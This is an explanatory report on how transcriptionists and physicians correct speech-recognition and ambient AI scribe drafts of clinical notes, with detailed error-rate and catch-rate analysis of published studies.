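# Human Editing of Clinical Speech Recognition and What It Teaches About Reviewing AI Output

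## How dictated medical notes are made and checked

Doctors have to keep a written record of what they find and do, and many dictate their notes on operations, clinic visits and X-rays. For decades, trained workers called medical transcriptionists turned this speech into documents. Since around 2000, hospitals have passed much of the typing to speech recognition software, and more recently to AI systems that compose the note themselves. People still correct what the software produces. Once a physician approves the text, it becomes the signed note, which is the legal record. Other clinicians rely on it for treatment, and it also matters for billing and in court.

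Hospitals therefore have more than two decades of experience with people routinely correcting machine-written text. How well correction works depends on who checks the text and what they can compare it with. Four methods have spread, roughly in the order of the table below. Under all four, the clinician who saw the patient or read the scan signs the document. "Draft" means machine-written text that no one has corrected yet.

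| Method | Who makes the text | Who checks it | What they check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed transcription | Transcriptionist, from a recording | Physician | Memory, often a day old |
| Back-end speech recognition | Software makes a draft after the dictation | Transcriptionist, then physician | The audio (transcriptionist); memory (physician) |
| Front-end speech recognition | Software makes a draft as the physician speaks | Physician alone | Fresh memory, and on some systems the audio |
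| Ambient AI scribe | Software writes a summary from a recorded consultation | Clinician alone | Memory of the consultation |

### Methods with a transcriptionist

Lai and Vergo (1997), in *MedSpeak*, described typed transcription in American radiology departments. They worked for IBM and were designing a product to replace it, so they had a reason to notice its faults, but their account is specific. A radiologist picked up a microphone, read the patient's details off a form and dictated while looking at the film, often so fast that even a human listener struggled to follow. Radiologists dictated 100 reports a day on average, and a transcriptionist typed each one from the recording. In larger hospitals the report could take 24 hours to come back for signature, and by then the radiologist had dictated another hundred reports. Many doctors told Lai and Vergo that they didn't know at that point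 whether the transcription was correct, and that they mostly looked for typos and spelling errors. Where the transcriptionist had left a gap because the speech was unclear, the doctor had often forgotten the case and had to send for the film again.

Even before speech recognition software wrote the drafts, a doctor's signature was weak evidence that anyone had compared the note with what the doctor said, because the doctor only proofread what the transcriptionist had typed from the audio.

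In back-end speech recognition, the physician dictates as before, and software then drafts the note from the recording. The transcriptionist corrects the draft against the audio instead of typing the note from scratch, and the physician signs it. *Speech Recognition Technology*, an undated web page from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), the American trade body for transcriptionists, states that the editor must listen to the voice file while proofreading. For The Record, a trade magazine for health records staff, described a typical sequence in which the editor receives the draft after the patient's and physician's details have been checked, listens and corrects, flags anything inconsistent for the physician, and uploads the document for review and signature.

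The draft saves typing time but does much less to shorten the wait for a signature. Radiology Today, another trade magazine, quoted a turnaround of 40 minutes for a progress report with back-end recognition, against two hours with ordinary transcription. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. Half of the notes were back with the physician within about an hour of dictation. The physician then took a median of 23 hours and 25 minutes to sign, and one note waited 146 days. Zhou and colleagues call this interval "physician review time", but it measures how long the note waited, not how long anyone spent reading it. The median wait is about as long as the one that had weakened the radiologists' memories twenty years earlier.

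Physicians also had a reason not to check the notes closely. A commentator named van Terheyden told For The Record (2013) that with a back-end system he would expect the medical editor to have reviewed the document, "so my editing would be minimal."

### Methods without one

With front-end speech recognition, the physician dictates straight into the record and is the only person who corrects the text. Lai and Vergo were building an early version for radiology, IBM's MedSpeak. The radiologist dictated while looking at the film, said "End Dictation", read the text on the screen, fixed any wrong words and signed electronically. At one hospital, the time from dictation to signature fell from around 50 hours to a couple of minutes. Lai and Vergo speculated that reports would also match the findings better, because the radiologist still had the film in front of them when signing.

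MedSpeak kept the audio too. A radiologist who was unsure of a passage could replay it, or have a second person listen and correct the report, though that person could not sign it. Rival radiology products from Kurzweil and Dragon had no playback at the time. Even when a system keeps the recording, the physician has to decide to listen to it, whereas back-end editors are required to listen as part of their job.

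Turnaround was quick, but Lai and Vergo acknowledged that radiologists now did the editing that transcriptionists used to do. According to van Terheyden, front-end use removes "that extra set of eyes".

An ambient AI scribe also removes the need for dictation. A microphone captures the clinician's conversation with the patient, speech recognition transcribes it, and a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) drafts a structured note for the clinician to review and sign (Meijer and de Jong, 2026, *Transforming Cardiology with AI*).

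In *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, Gładysz, Fiumedinisi and colleagues (2026) tested such a scribe alongside a secretary's typed transcription and front-end dictation, with two hand and plastic surgeons and actors playing the patients. For the ambient method, a smartphone app recorded the whole appointment. The surgeon then dictated any missing examination details into the same recording, since a microphone cannot pick up what a surgeon sees or feels. One program transcribed the recording, and another arranged the content under headings for diagnosis, history, findings and plan. The surgeon reviewed and corrected the draft, but the procedure had no step for replaying the recording.

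The same team tried a hybrid, in which the surgeon dictated after the visit and the language model rewrote the dictation as a structured note. Dictation software and scribes can therefore overlap, but the difference between them matters to the person checking the note. Typed transcription and the two older forms of speech recognition are meant to reproduce the physician's words, while a language model generates new wording and can omit information. The clinician therefore has to check for missing information too.

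### When each method spread

*A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (Johnson, Lapkin and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1975 system that took one isolated word at a time and recognised 97.3 percent of them from a male speaker. Radiology was the first medical field to try the technology seriously, and the early results were poor. *Computerized radiologic reporting with voice data-entry* (Leeming, Porter and colleagues, 1981) reported that accurate entry by voice took significantly longer than entry by keyboard. Kurzweil Applied Intelligence released the first version of VoiceRad in 1986, according to *Speech recognition companies hope radiologists embrace new products*, a trade report published by Diagnostic Imaging in autumn 1996. A decade after that release, Kurzweil dominated the radiology market, which was still tiny.

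One obstacle was that these products needed discrete speech, with a pause after every word. Continuous speech is harder for software because neighbouring words run together and change each other's sound. A recogniser therefore combines the sound with a language model, in the older sense of a table of how likely words are to follow one another. Radiologists use a narrow range of phrases, which makes the next word easier to predict. A built-in weakness of this method is that the software can only output words in its vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a draft that had a patient "driving an Academy" instead of "driving a Camry".

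IBM launched MedSpeak in September 1996 and called it the first commercial product to handle continuous speech in real time. The company claimed 95 percent accuracy for native speakers with North American accents. It also estimated that transcription cost $12,000 to $15,000 a year per radiologist, which MedSpeak was meant to save. At the same time, Articulate Systems was preparing PowerScribe, which recorded the dictation and transcribed it later in a batch, as back-end systems do. The newsletter article *Continuous speech transcription* (1997) reported that experts expected transcriptionists to keep their jobs for the time being, because someone still had to edit the text. Later tests supported this view. In a 2003 comparison on 206 pathology reports, which Johnson and colleagues include in their review, speech recognition was 93.6 percent accurate and human transcription 99.6 percent.

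Large institutions settled on back-end editing in the 2000s. AHDI's web page already describes it as the method used by large institutions and clinics, with only "a relatively few physicians" using front-end software. The page probably dates from the first half of that decade, because it credits the Dragon dictation program to ScanSoft, which renamed itself Nuance in 2005.

Hospitals moved to front-end dictation slowly and unevenly in the 2010s. For most of the decade they were running both front-end and back-end systems, and some notes were still typed from scratch. In *Method Matters* (Chavis, August 2012), a transcriptionist and physician assistant said that "everyone seems to be transitioning to back-end speech recognition". She added that most organisations would have liked to go straight to front-end use, which promised to eliminate much of the transcription, but physicians resisted.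 AHDI's *Speech Recognition Best Practices* (2016) still described back-end recognition as gaining on traditional transcription. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues wrote that front-end use was growing while many American institutions kept their back-end systems.

Ambient scribes have spread faster, beginning in about 2023. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 73 percent of American hospitals used AI for ambient documentation in 2025. They analyzed national survey data from 2,203 hospitals. The share using any generative AI rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025.

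A hospital counts as a user even if few of its doctors use the tool, and surveys of doctors give much lower figures. Doximity, an online network for physicians, found that 29 percent of those it surveyed in January 2026 used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes, up from 20 percent in April 2025. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28 percent used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, a broader category than scribes. In Britain, *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14 percent of 1,003 general practitioners were using ambient AI in August 2025.

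Even physicians who use a scribe may use it for only some of their notes. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, cites one health system where over 7,000 physicians used them in more than 2.5 million encounters over 14 months. That averages roughly 25 encounters per physician per month, a small part of most doctors' caseloads, although some of those physicians presumably started late in the period.

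### How to count errors

The usual measure of a draft's accuracy is its error rate. Someone prepares a correct reference text, lines the draft up against it and counts three kinds of difference: words the draft adds (insertions), words it leaves out (deletions) and words it replaces with others (substitutions). Then:

error rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in the reference text

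Suppose a doctor dictates this sentence of 20 words:

> The scan shows no distal obstruction, and the patient can go home on Tuesday with a prescription for ten tablets.

The software returns:

> The scan shows distal obstruction, and the patient can go back home on Tuesday with a prescription for two tablets.

The draft has one deletion ("no"), one insertion ("back") and one substitution ("two" for "ten"). The error rate is 3/20, or 15 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because there is no limit on the number of insertions.

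Drafts are scored against a reference transcript of what the doctor said. Zhou and colleagues had a student transcribe each recording by playing it repeatedly at different speeds, with two physicians supervising. If a doctor says "left" but means "right", "left" still counts as correct in the draft.

A bigger problem is that the error rate gives every word the same weight. If the software's only mistake in the 20-word sentence is to drop "no", the error rate is 1/20, or 5 percent, and the note reports a blockage that the patient doesn't have. Dropping only the "the" before "patient" gives the same rate but misleads no reader. Zhou and colleagues found a real case of the opposite error. A physician dictated that there was distal biliary obstruction, a blockage in the lower bile duct, and the software inserted a "no".

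Word error rates are also confused with the share of notes that contain any error. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) lists word error rates from 7.4 percent for general dictation to as high as 97 to 98 percent for nursing documentation, with emergency department notes at 71 percent. But according to the paper's own introduction, 71 percent is the proportion of emergency notes with at least one error. The two measures can differ widely. In the study by Zhou and colleagues that produced the 7.4 percent figure, 96.3 percent of the drafts had at least one error.

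Researchers ask whether an error matters, since getting a "no" wrong can matter more than getting a "the" wrong. Zhou and colleagues call an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, either directly through treatment decisions or indirectly through billing or litigation. Two practising physicians judged each error independently, agreed 85.7 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Because the definition covers potential effects, the count can include errors that harmed no one. In one example, a prescription was for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software left out the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist who edited the note nor the physician who signed it corrected the omission.

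The error rate of a finished note doesn't measure how well the reviewer did, because the note's accuracy may be due more to the software than to the reviewer. A better measure of the reviewer's work is the catch rate, the share of errors in the draft that are gone when the reviewer finishes. A reviewer who receives a draft with ten errors and leaves one has a catch rate of 90 percent, while a reviewer who receives two errors and leaves one has a catch rate of 50 percent, even though the finished notes are equally accurate.

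Published studies often give only the number of errors before and after review. Subtracting one from the other slightly understates how many errors the reviewer caught, because reviewers also introduce errors. One transcriptionist in Zhou and colleagues' sample, for example, typed "hom" for "him". If a draft has 40 errors and a reviewer fixes 36 but adds two, six remain. The reviewer caught 90 percent of the original errors, but subtraction gives 85 percent.

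This arithmetic doesn't apply neatly to ambient scribes, because a summary has no word-for-word reference text. Two good notes of the same consultation can share few sentences. Gładysz and colleagues instead scored their notes on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from invented content, with up to five points for each.

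## How many errors transcriptionists and physicians remove

The best measurement of this kind of review comes from Zhou and colleagues, who studied 217 notes from 2016. The notes came from 144 physicians at two health systems, Partners HealthCare in Boston and UCHealth in Colorado. They included 83 office notes, 75 discharge summaries and 59 operative notes, and all went through the same back-end system from the software company Nuance. For each note, the researchers compared the draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note with the reference text to count the errors that remained after each reviewer.

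The researchers drew a random sample from routine work, and the ethics boards waived consent, so the transcriptionists and physicians presumably worked as they always did. People in an experiment may read more carefully if they know someone will count their mistakes.

### From draft to signed note

| | Draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
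| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with any error | 209 (96%) | 126 (58%) | 92 (42%) |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (64%) | 32 (15%) | 17 (8%) |

The average dictation was 507 words long. Its draft had about 38 errors, two of them clinically significant. After the transcriptionist edited it, about two errors of any kind were left.

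The catch rates follow from the table:

- Transcriptionists, all errors: (8,161 − 461) / 8,161 = 94 percent
- Transcriptionists, clinically significant errors: (468 − 41) / 468 = 91 percent
- Physicians, all errors: (461 − 328) / 461 = 29 percent
- Physicians, clinically significant errors: (41 − 21) / 41 = 49 percent

Transcriptionists and physicians together removed about 96 percent of the errors, both overall and among the clinically significant ones. But one signed note in 13 still had a clinically significant error.

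These are net rates, so they slightly understate how many errors each reviewer caught. The annotators also marked a run of missing or wrong words as one error, so a strict word error rate for drafts would have been higher than 7.4 percent.

The paper contains two misprints that affect these figures. It gives 129 as the number of edited notes with any error, but its breakdown and percentage both imply 126. It also gives both 239 and 128 as the number of errors in office notes after editing. Only 128 fits the total of 461, and it is also closer to the project's preliminary results. Payne and Zhou (2017), in *A National Web Conference on Improving Health IT Safety*, reported 96 errors in 55 edited office notes, a rate that would give about 145 for all 83.

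### Comparing the two reviewers

The gap between 94 and 29 percent is poor evidence that transcriptionists are better at finding errors, because the physicians received only the errors that a trained editor had already missed. Suppose a draft has 180 errors that are easy to spot and 20 that are hard, and two equally good reviewers each catch every easy error and half of the hard ones they see. The first reviewer removes 190 of the 200 errors, or 95 percent. The second starts with the ten remaining hard errors and removes five, or 50 percent.

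The physicians also worked under worse conditions. The transcriptionists had the audio, while the physicians generally had only their memory of a dictation that was often a day old. The drafts had about one error every 14 words, but the edited notes the physicians reviewed had about one every 240, and rarer errors make it easier for a reader to stop looking for them.

The catch rate leaves out some of what the physicians did. They added information to 59 of the notes and deleted information from 37. The reference text records what the physician dictated, so the catch rate doesn't count it when a physician adds a finding they forgot to dictate. But if a physician deletes a whole sentence that contains an error, the calculation counts that as a catch, even if the physician didn't notice the error.

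Physicians removed 49 percent of the clinically significant errors (only 20 of 41) and 27 percent of the others. If the errors were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 49 percent would run from about 34 to 64 percent, but the real uncertainty is larger because one note can contain several errors.

The kinds of error they removed also differed. This table works out the catch rates from the paper's counts:

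| Kind of error | Draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note | Transcriptionists removed | Physicians removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 2,829 | 174 | 133 | 94% | 24% |
| Added words | 2,200 | 99 | 81 | 96% | 18% |
| Wrong numbers | 214 | 12 | 10 | 94% | 17% |
| Nonsense in place of the real words | 574 | 31 | 12 | 95% | 61% |

The transcriptionists' removal rates barely vary across types of error. The physicians removed most of the nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" where the doctor had said "follow up in 3 to 5 days", but they left most of the missing words, added words and wrong numbers. One would expect this of people reading without the audio, because nonsense looks wrong on the page, while a sentence with a missing word or a wrong number can still read well.

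Physicians also did much better on office notes, where they removed 75 of 128 errors (59 percent), than on discharge summaries and operative notes, where they removed 58 of 333 (17 percent). It isn't clear why, and the difference may partly be luck. In the 55 office notes that Payne and Zhou covered, physicians removed two thirds of the errors. Subtracting those from the final counts leaves 32 errors in the other 28 office notes, and physicians removed only 11 of them.

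### The errors that got through

Clinically significant errors made up 5.7 percent of the errors in the drafts but 8.9 percent of those left after the transcriptionist's editing. Of the significant errors, 8.8 percent survived editing, compared with 5.5 percent of the rest. The difference is small, but it means the overall error rate makes editing look slightly safer than it was. After the physicians' review, clinically significant errors fell to 6.4 percent of those remaining.

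Medication errors fell from 186 in the drafts to 15 after editing and six after signature. Diagnosis errors fell from 175 to 21 after editing, but physicians then removed only three. Transcriptionists removed 30 of the 45 errors in physical examination findings, and the other 15 remained in the signed notes. The counts after editing are small, and one bad note could account for several of the errors.

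Some of the errors left in signed notes are hard to explain if the physician read the note. When a transcriptionist can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous mark such as "??__??" for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found these marks in 16 signed notes, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. They checked the patients' later records and found no sign that the omissions had carried over into other documents. Without a count of the blanks that physicians did fill, we can't calculate what share they caught.

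A blank can also be filled in incorrectly. In one example from Payne and Zhou's slides, neither the software nor the transcriptionist could identify the name of a drug. It was celecoxib, but the signed note had naproxen, a different anti-inflammatory painkiller. The number of errors stayed the same, but the note arguably became more dangerous, because a later reader can see a blank and ask about it but has little reason to question naproxen.

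Other errors passed through all three stages unchanged. A patient's "daily staining", which referred to menstrual bleeding, became "daily standing" and stayed that way. Another draft left out a gluten allergy and the patient's heavy periods, and neither reviewer put them back. One signed note still had "grown mass" instead of "groin mass".

### Worse drafts, similar notes

The error rate of the draft had little to do with the error rate of the edited note. Discharge summaries had 8.9 errors per 100 words before editing and other documents had 6.6, but both had 0.4 afterward. Surgeons' drafts had 6.0 errors per 100 words and other physicians' drafts had 8.1, and that difference also disappeared after a transcriptionist edited them. Long notes had no higher error rates than short ones at any stage.

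The two health systems differed more after editing than before it. Zhou and colleagues call them A and B and don't reveal which is which:

| Mean errors per 100 words | Draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution A | 7.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Institution B | 6.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Institution A had slightly worse drafts than B, although that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Its signed notes had a third as many errors as B's, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). This gap arose during the transcriptionists' editing. Based on these averages, A's transcriptionists removed about 96 percent of the errors and B's removed about 89 percent. Physicians at both institutions then lowered the error rate by about 0.1.

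A may have had better editors or given them better working conditions, but the study can't confirm this because the two institutions edited different mixes of documents, with Partners supplying all the office notes. The comparison shows that two groups of professionals working on drafts from the same software can let through very different numbers of errors. A hospital that buys a speech recognition system can't assume that it will also get the 94 percent.

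### How reliable the counts are

Even the researchers had trouble finding the errors. Two annotators, a computational linguist and a medical student, both marked up 33 of the 651 note versions, most of them edited notes. Together they found 329 errors, but 158 of these were marked by only one annotator. Most of the 158 were small changes to ordinary English, where it can be hard to tell whether a transcriptionist made a mistake or tidied up a sentence. But 32 involved clinical information.

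The researchers didn't have both annotators check the full set, so the totals leave out errors that a single annotator overlooked. This probably matters most in the edited notes, where the remaining errors are subtle. If the annotators missed a quarter of the errors in the edited notes and none in the drafts, there would have been about 615 errors after editing, and the transcriptionists' catch rate would fall only from 94 to 92 percent. The physicians' rate is less certain because it is calculated from two small counts that both depend on finding the subtle errors.

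The reference text may also have favoured the transcriptionists, because the student who prepared it could refer to the transcriptionist's version. A student who couldn't hear a word clearly may have accepted what the transcriptionist had written. If that word was wrong, the error wasn't counted, and if the draft had been right, the transcriptionist's mistake was counted as a correction.

Judgements of clinical significance are less reliable than the error counts. In Payne and Zhou's preliminary results, about 68 of 169 drafts (40 percent) had a clinically significant error. In the final paper, 138 of 217 did. Even if all 48 added drafts had such an error, the total would have been only 116. Either the physicians judged the errors again, more strictly, or the preliminary figure was wrong. In both sets of results, though, transcriptionists reduced the share of notes with a significant error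 by roughly four fifths, from 40 to 7 percent in the preliminary figures and from 64 to 15 percent in the final ones.

None of these figures measures harm to patients. Atiku and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of speech recognition in health care and found little research that linked accuracy to patient safety.

### Compared with typed text

A hospital choosing a method needs to compare the 0.4 errors per 100 words in edited drafts with the error rate in notes typed from scratch. Zhou and colleagues report 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, citing their earlier study. That figure appears to come from work on a spell checker, since Payne and Zhou's slides list an error rate of 0.5 percent for 315 notes in that project. Less than 4 percent of those errors were real words in the wrong place, which is the kind of mistake that speech recognition mostly makes. A spelling study also has no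 recording to check against, so it can't detect words the writer left out. The 0.45 figure is therefore probably too low for a fair comparison.

Tests of transcriptionists typing from recordings give a better baseline, although they are small and old. In the 2003 pathology comparison, human transcription was 99.6 percent accurate, or about 0.4 errors per 100 words. In *Voice recognition software versus a traditional transcription service for physician charting* (Zick and Olsen, 2001), two emergency physicians dictated 47 charts with speech recognition software and with a transcription service. The service was 99.7 percent accurate and the software 98.5 percent. Dragon Systems donated its software for the study. The measurements may also be rough, because the software's error rate was five times the service's, but its charts needed only about twice as many corrections (2.5 per chart against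 1.2).

Typed transcription had 0.3 to 0.4 errors per 100 words in these studies, about the same as the edited drafts in 2016. Transcriptionists who edited drafts with an error every 14 words seem to have produced text about as accurate as if they had typed it themselves. No one tested this directly, though. Zhou and colleagues didn't have anyone type the same dictations from scratch, and the studies counted errors in different ways.

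*Risks and benefits of speech recognition for clinical documentation* (2015), a systematic review by Hodgson and Coiera, gives averages of 0.02 to 0.40 errors per report for dictation with typed transcription, and 0.05 to 6.66 for speech recognition. The edited notes in 2016 had 2.1 errors each, far above the range for typed transcription. The difference may be partly due to length, because most of the studies in the review came from radiology, where reports are often much shorter than 500 words, and a longer document has more room for errors. Hodgson and Coiera called the evidence for using speech recognition weak.

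### Newer drafts and automatic checkers

The catch rates come from one vendor's software in one year, and the accuracy of drafts varies widely between products. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, tested ten systems on 200 dictated records. Median word error rates ranged from 3.7 percent for the best to 33.9 percent for the worst.

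The same group then had one person read 100 published surgical case reports aloud and fed the recordings to eight systems. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) found median word error rates between 4 and 15 percent. Between 30 and 68 percent of each system's transcripts had at least one clinically significant error, compared with 64 percent of the 2016 drafts that Zhou and colleagues studied. Even in 2026, then, a hospital could buy software whose drafts needed as much correction as those. The two studies define and count errors differently, however, so the figures don't show that the worst systems have failed to improve in ten years. Neither study tested whether transcriptionists would still remove 94 percent of the errors from the best drafts, which have far fewer to find.

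In the best of the eight systems, GPT-5, a large language model from OpenAI, corrected transcripts from another OpenAI program without access to the audio. The uncorrected transcripts contained 89 clinically significant errors. GPT-5 fixed 51 and introduced four, a net reduction of 53 percent. It used context to replace "flucocytosine" with flucloxacillin, the antibiotic that fitted the patient's infection. But it could not correct "6%" to "60%", and it changed one "malformation" to "malignant". The researchers warn that GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the case reports were already public.

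That 53 percent is close to the 49 percent that physicians removed in 2016, also without the audio. The physicians had the harder job because a transcriptionist had already removed the errors that were easiest to find. Transcriptionists, who had both the draft and the recording, removed 91 percent.

Zhou's team had tried a simpler automatic checker. *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, the project's final report to its funder, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a program that had learned from 137,247 office notes which words usually follow one another. It flagged sentences with unlikely wording, such as "There is no facial Miami" for "There is no facial hypomimia" (a loss of facial expression). The team tested it on 598 sentences, 293 of which had errors. The program flagged 93 percent of the sentences with errors, and 72 percent of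 its flags were correct.

A much larger share of the program's flags would be false on a note that a transcriptionist had already edited. Nearly half of the test sentences had errors, and the program wrongly flagged about a third of the clean ones. An edited note of 30 sentences might have two with errors. At the same rates, the program would flag both and about ten clean sentences. Five flags in six would be false, and a physician would probably soon start to ignore them.

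A different program looked for words that made sense in the sentence but not in the note as a whole. In one example, the note said "She is on Lasix", a drug that removes excess fluid, but the patient had bipolar disorder and was taking lithium. The program found only 23 percent of the errors, and about three quarters of the words it flagged were not errors.

By 2019, when the project ended, front-end dictation had become the main form of speech recognition at both health systems, according to Zhou. Physicians there now had to correct most drafts themselves. Transcriptionists had removed 7,700 of the 7,833 errors corrected in the 2016 notes.

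## Correcting a draft compared with typing from scratch

Hospitals bought back-end speech recognition partly to save labour. How much it saves depends on how much of a transcriptionist's time went into typing, because someone still has to listen to the recording and work out what the doctor meant. That person now also has to find the errors in the software's draft.

### What the editor does

The editor reads the draft while listening to the recording. Jefferson Howe, who helped manage health records at Maine Medical Center, said in an interview for *Shifting Gears* (Chavis, 2007) that editors often have to listen "ahead of the cursor" and that the best ones read ahead and take in text quickly. But they can't skim as speed readers do, because they have to look at each word and decide whether it belongs.

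The editor has to notice where the draft differs from the recording. Chapman (2015), in *Realistic Expectations Key to Speech Recognition Success*, quotes Sherry Roth, a physician assistant who also edits. She reads reports aloud and listens for places where her words don't match the doctor's, because "your eyes can very easily slide over something." A draft can be badly wrong and still look like a medical note. Roop (2015), in *The Human Touch*, describes a physician who warned a hospital that a patient had a severe allergy to penicillin and morphine. The draft told the staff to start penicillin and "give her some of the morphine".

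Once editors know that a draft is wrong, they have to work out what the doctor said. If the speech is unclear, that takes medical knowledge and often some research. *2007 Medical Transcription Survey* (David, 2024) reports the answers of 3,809 transcriptionists, nine in ten of whom worked in the United States. The respondents were volunteers, and AHDI members were probably overrepresented. Over 90 percent used reference works, online and on the desk. Fewer than half consulted particular colleagues, perhaps because 72 percent worked mainly from home.

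It also helps to know the speaker. David writes that transcriptionists work faster and more accurately once they develop an "ear" for individual doctors. Many had little chance to develop one. In the survey, 59 percent worked for multiple doctors at multiple hospitals or practices, and 82 people said they transcribed for a thousand clinicians or more. Half called unclear speech a significant problem, but only 3 percent said the same of regional American accents.

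David's group at Bentley also studied transcription work directly. In *Listening To What is Said*, David, Garcia and colleagues (2009) used an ethnography (a long field study of people at work) and conversation analysis (the study of how people organise talk). They concluded that transcriptionists combine skilled routines with an understanding of how recorded dictation is put together, and advised against fully automating the work. In *Understanding the Work of Medical Transcriptionists in the Production of Medical Records*, Garcia, David and Chand (2010) analysed interviews with transcriptionists about their methods and found several kinds of skill that the software of the time lacked.

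Dictation needs this understanding partly because doctors don't speak in finished sentences. They change their minds, go back and give instructions to the typist. Juergen Fritsch, chief scientist at the speech recognition company M\*Modal, told Chapman that the software did well with people who planned what to say and worse with those who thought while talking. A human listener can often tell that a doctor has abandoned a sentence and started again. If the software writes down every word, the editor has to work out which ones belong in the note.

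Correcting a draft can mean changing a single letter or typing whole passages. M\*Modal's software left a gap when its confidence in a passage fell below a set level. Fritsch reasoned that a wrong guess might mislead the transcriptionist. Linda Sullivan, who ran a transcription company, complained to Chapman that whole blocks of text were missing although the audio seemed fine, and that her editors had to retype entire paragraphs.

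The editor then tidies the grammar and layout, and policy partly determines how much to change. At Maine Medical Center, if a doctor said that heart sounds were normal and the draft had "heart sounds, normal", editors left it alone. Howe called this the "Chevy" version of a report and thought the "Cadillac" version, with full sentences and punctuation, wasn't worth the cost. He also wanted all editors to edit consistently, because the software learned from their corrections. If a hospital adopts such a policy along with speech recognition, its editors will speed up partly because they are doing less.

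Editors send anything they can't resolve to the physician as a blank or a flag. This also takes judgement, because AHDI's quality guidance, as David describes it, counts both failing to flag a problem and overusing flags as major errors. Editors got little help in learning when to flag. In the survey, 21 percent said they were never told how a flag had been resolved, and 29 percent said they were rarely told. An editor who can't see the signed note may flag the same phrase from the same doctor for years.

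People in the trade disagreed about whether typists could easily switch to editing drafts. Jay Vance, who ran a transcription company, told Chavis that a good transcriptionist would usually make a good editor. Sullivan said that many never made the transition. Transcriptionists and software companies told David that the skills were distinct, and that some good typists were poor editors and vice versa. Experienced staff also worried that newer colleagues deferred to the software, a form of automation complacency.

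### A randomised trial

The only randomised trial in Johnson and colleagues' review found that correcting drafts took longer than typing. In that trial, *Speech Recognition as a Transcription Aid*, Mohr, Turner and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned dictations by physicians in endocrinology and psychiatry to either ordinary transcription or back-end speech recognition. They also assigned the secretaries and transcriptionists at random, because a hospital might otherwise give the software its clearest speakers and keenest staff.

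The trial covered 2,354 reports. Mohr and colleagues recorded how long each dictation lasted and how long staff took to turn it into a finished document, then compared staff time per minute of dictation. The last column below is calculated from the first.

| Staff | Productivity when editing (typing = 100%) | Confidence interval | Extra time for the same dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinology secretaries | 87.3% | 83.3–92.3% | 15% |
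| Psychiatry transcriptionists | 63.3% | 54.0–74.0% | 58% |
| Psychiatry secretaries | 55.8% | 44.6–68.0% | 79% |

All three intervals lie well below 100 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Productivity also depended on who dictated the note, who processed it and the type of note. According to Johnson and colleagues, fast typists had some difficulty adapting, slower ones benefited more, and recordings of three minutes or less were a problem.

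Johnson and colleagues also give the total minutes for dictating and transcribing. In psychiatry, the totals also show that editing was slower, at 65.2 minutes with speech recognition against 38.1 without it for the transcriptionists, and 36.5 against 30.5 for the secretaries. In endocrinology, the total was 23.7 minutes with speech recognition and 25.4 without, which Johnson and colleagues count as an improvement. This shorter total is compatible with lower productivity if the dictations that went to the software happened to be shorter. Productivity per dictated minute is the better guide to whether editing saves work because, unlike the total, it largely doesn't depend on the length of the dictation.

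The trial's results may not hold for later systems, since the software dates from around 2000. Participants had six hours of training, and Johnson and colleagues note that Mohr's team recommended a month of practice beforehand, so some of the lost time may have come from people learning a new job. Mohr and colleagues limited their conclusion to the technology as they had implemented it, in an organisation that already had a working system for processing documents.

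### Later claims of large gains

Within a few years the industry was reporting the opposite result. The software vendors in Chavis's 2007 article put the typical gain at 25 to 50 percent once staff were used to the system. Carol Weishar, who managed transcription at Advanced Healthcare, a group of 14 clinics in Wisconsin, reported "about 35% to 40%". She was a customer with nothing to sell, but she was describing her own project, and the article doesn't explain how she measured the gain. The gain took three or four months to appear. Her fastest typists gained only 10 to 15 percent, and most of the improvement came from slow and average typists.

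The idea that editing doubles output has even less evidence behind it. It comes up in Chavis's article only when Vance asks what would happen if an employer halved the pay rate for editing and productivity didn't double. At half the rate, staff paid by the line would have to double their output to avoid losing money.

Transcriptionists at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) nearly doubled their output when they corrected speech recognition drafts instead of typing. They averaged 18 reports an hour by correcting and 10 by typing, a gain of 80 percent. AuntMinnie's *Transcriptionist proofreaders ease transition to speech recognition* reports these results, which Kenneth Crane of UPMC presented at a radiology conference in 2005. The hospital made the measurement, not a vendor, but the team was testing a system it had put together itself. The article gives no sample size or count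 of the errors left in the reports, and it mentions no random assignment. Radiology also suits the software better than psychiatry does because it uses a narrower range of phrases.

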